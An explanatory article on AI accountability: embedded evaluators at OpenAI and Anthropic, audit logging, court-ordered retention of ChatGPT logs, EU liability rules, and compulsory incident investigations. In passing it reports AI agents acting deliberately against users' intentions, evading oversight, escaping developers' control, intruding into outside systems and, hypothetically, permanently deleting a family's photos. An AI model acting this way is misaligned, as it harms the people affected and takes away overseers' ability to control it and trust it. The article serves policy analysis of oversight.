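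- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience, which makes this closer to consultancy than to accountability, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

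The fourth assessor, Apollo Research, proposes in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach would be a good candidate. An evaluator with the July transcripts could replay them and count the real and false alerts.

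The hardest negotiations have been over publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text.

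Some of what evaluators learn will therefore stay inside the company. Anthropic lists compute and training information among what it can't share publicly, so readers may get an evaluator's conclusion about a training run without the figures behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. If an OpenAI employee describes a problem and the company declines to confirm it formally, Apollo can publish that OpenAI declined. Readers can then tell whether the evaluator found no problem or wasn't free to report one.

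The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These rules reduce one kind of pressure on evaluators, but an evaluator still needs the company's agreement to return. None of the commitments gives the public a legal right to the evaluation.

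### What a near-continuous record costs

A regulator could receive records automatically instead of asking for access each time. The closest large example is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of trading in US shares and options. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build it. Two years earlier, share prices had plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and regulators had needed months to reconstruct the trading.

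The database follows each order from its origin through every change, transfer, cancellation and sale. Brokers generally report a day's events by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day, so regulators can use the record to reconstruct a crash but not to stop one.

The budget for 2024 was about $250 million, or about $2.50 per million events, assuming 400 billion events a day and 250 trading days a year. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges pass their share of the costs to brokers. A federal appeals court set the approval aside in July 2025, partly because the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

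Critics also objected to a government database that could link trades to named people not suspected of wrongdoing. In 2024 a group of investors sued the SEC on constitutional grounds. The SEC had already let brokers leave out social security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it exempted them from reporting individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. A coded identifier still connects one customer's trades across several brokers, and a regulator who needs the name can ask the broker for it. SEC chairman Paul Atkins began a wider review of the system in 2025.

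A similar feed from AI developers would be harder to use. A share order has a price and a quantity, but an agent's transcript is mostly free text, which another model would have to read. OpenAI's review of its earlier runs cost more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, reviewing one company's runs would cost over $180 million a year. Regulators could instead collect a few fields, such as the time, model version, tool and permission. That would be cheaper and less invasive, but in those fields the Medicare intrusion might have looked like an ordinary series of web requests.

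### Deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

A court can require a company to keep records longer than the company promised its users. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete.

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The order overrode that practice for most consumer accounts and for many companies that used OpenAI's models in their own software. Most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep were not involved in the case. The order didn't affect customers with Zero Data Retention, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

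The news organisations asked for the logs to be preserved because someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely than other users to delete the chat, so the surviving logs could understate how often this happened. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to users who had nothing to do with the dispute. In October 2025 the court ended the general duty to preserve new logs, with effect from 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

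The magistrate judge then ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. If one chat in 10,000 reproduced an article, the sample would contain about 2,000 examples, enough for a good estimate of the rate. A sample is much less useful for investigating a particular incident, because the relevant chat probably won't be in it.

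The exemption for Zero Data Retention customers shows that privacy and accountability can conflict. Not storing the text protects users from a later court order, but it can also leave less evidence of a company's mistakes.

### Limiting what readers can see

European data-protection law also gives companies reasons both to delete records and to keep them. Companies must keep personal data no longer than they need it and, in many cases, delete it when the person asks. Exceptions cover legal obligations and legal claims. If the AI Act required a deployer to keep logs for six months, a customer couldn't normally get the required entries deleted before then. After that, the deployer would need another reason to keep them.

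Deleting an entry would break a hash chain, so the retailer could store customers' text in separate files that it can delete, and put only random identifiers and hashes in the chain. It should also add a random secret to each text before hashing it, and delete the secret along with the file, so that nobody can recover a phone number by guessing.

Chan and colleagues worry that a government or a deployer could abuse its power by spying on AI agents' users. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through a few large companies.

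They propose giving each reader the least detail and the fewest records that a legitimate task requires. For the retailer, that could look like this:

| Reader and task | Level of detail | Number of records |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator studying how often agents delete data | Totals only | All runs, counted by the retailer |
| Auditor checking that the approval rule works | Entries with customers' details removed | A random sample |
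| Investigator of the deleted table | Full entries, with names where necessary | The run in question, after showing a compelling need |

An independent adjudicator could approve requests for identifiable records. Chan and colleagues also suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data.

These measures restrict outside readers much more than the company that holds the logs. The retailer would still have every entry, and so would a large AI developer with millions of users. Only short retention or an outside custodian limits the company too. But short retention destroys evidence of harms that develop slowly, so it suits routine transcripts better than records of approvals and permission changes, which contain little about customers.

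Trade secrets raise a similar concern, which has a stronger lobby behind it. Developers worry that embedded evaluators could take confidential methods to a rival. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The second measure could weaken accountability, because few organisations can do this work and comparing developers is part of its value. Having colleagues observe could also discourage employees from speaking freely to an evaluator.

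Encrypting each entry with its own key would let a developer disclose only the relevant entries. But if the developer chooses which entries to disclose, it could withhold an embarrassing alert as easily as a trade secret.

### How liability rewards record-keeping

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives companies a stronger reason to keep good records on their software, including AI systems, because poor records could lose them a lawsuit. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, so they would depend on how broadly the courts could interpret existing law.

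Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The retailer therefore couldn't claim for its customer table. But a family might be able to claim if it asked a household agent to tidy its photo archive and the agent permanently deleted the only copies.

1. The family has to present enough evidence to make its claim plausible.
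2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as the agent's log. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, for which it would probably need good records.

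Courts can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. That could help the family if the log shows the deletion but nobody can establish why the model requested it.

The incentive has a gap because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, and a company that never recorded the run may have nothing to withhold. A manufacturer might prefer to keep few logs if it expects them to show defects. The directive partly closes this gap with another presumption, for products that break mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Its recitals apply this presumption to products that lack legally required logging functions. But the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems hasn't started yet,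 and a household photo agent probably wouldn't count as one.

Liability can also be a reason to keep logs for much longer than six months. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and claims can arise up to ten years after the product reached the market. A manufacturer would want to keep its version and test records for that long. It could delete the family's conversations sooner, but would then have less evidence about that particular deletion.

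American companies face older laws. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state's case relies on public nuisance law and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls. The company's records of alerts and approvals would be among the best evidence for or against that allegation.

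The SEC and FINRA have no retention rules specific to AI, but their ordinary rules on supervision and record-keeping generally apply to financial firms whether a person or an AI system did the work, according to the lawyers and compliance executives in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026).

### Should investigations be compulsory?

A lawsuit can uncover records, but its purpose is to settle a claim between the parties. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR's study of four developers in May had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions. A full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the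 developer's proposed fix would work, which could take weeks or months.

METR addressed this proposal to the companies. The case for making investigations compulsory rests mostly on what happened when they were voluntary. OpenAI set the dates and subject of the Hugging Face investigation, Services Australia waited 83 days for an email, and the Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers. A company has the least reason to invite investigators when it expects them to find something serious. A pending US bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to CNA, but reporting alone wouldn't give anyone the right to investigate.

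The case against compulsion is that people write and say less when their words may be used against them. An engineer might stop recording doubts about a launch, and a company might run fewer dangerous tests or define "incident" more narrowly. OpenAI's recent experience could lead competitors to conclude that it is safer not to count their own incidents. Bonta's office says that the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times, and the figure is now part of the state's case. OpenAI complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

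Aviation shows that investigators can have the power to compel evidence and still get candid answers. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and any process for assigning blame must be separate. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records, but American law keeps the board's conclusions about an accident's cause out of lawsuits for damages. NASA runs a separate programme that accepts confidential reports of mistakes and near misses and offers people who report them limited protection from penalties.

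An AI investigator could work similarly, with the power to obtain logs, alerts and approvals whenever an agent affected someone outside the company, and to stop the company from deleting them. Interviews could have stronger protection, so that an engineer could explain why a run continued without supplying material for the state's complaint. The original records would still have to be available to courts. Otherwise, a company could keep its most damaging evidence from the courts by giving it to the investigator first.

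This division wouldn't remove every reason to stay silent, because the logs themselves can be damaging. It would have to come with a duty to record certain facts, including who received an alert and what they decided. Aircraft carry flight recorders because regulators require them. If an airline could choose not to install one, investigators might have no recording to subpoena after a crash.
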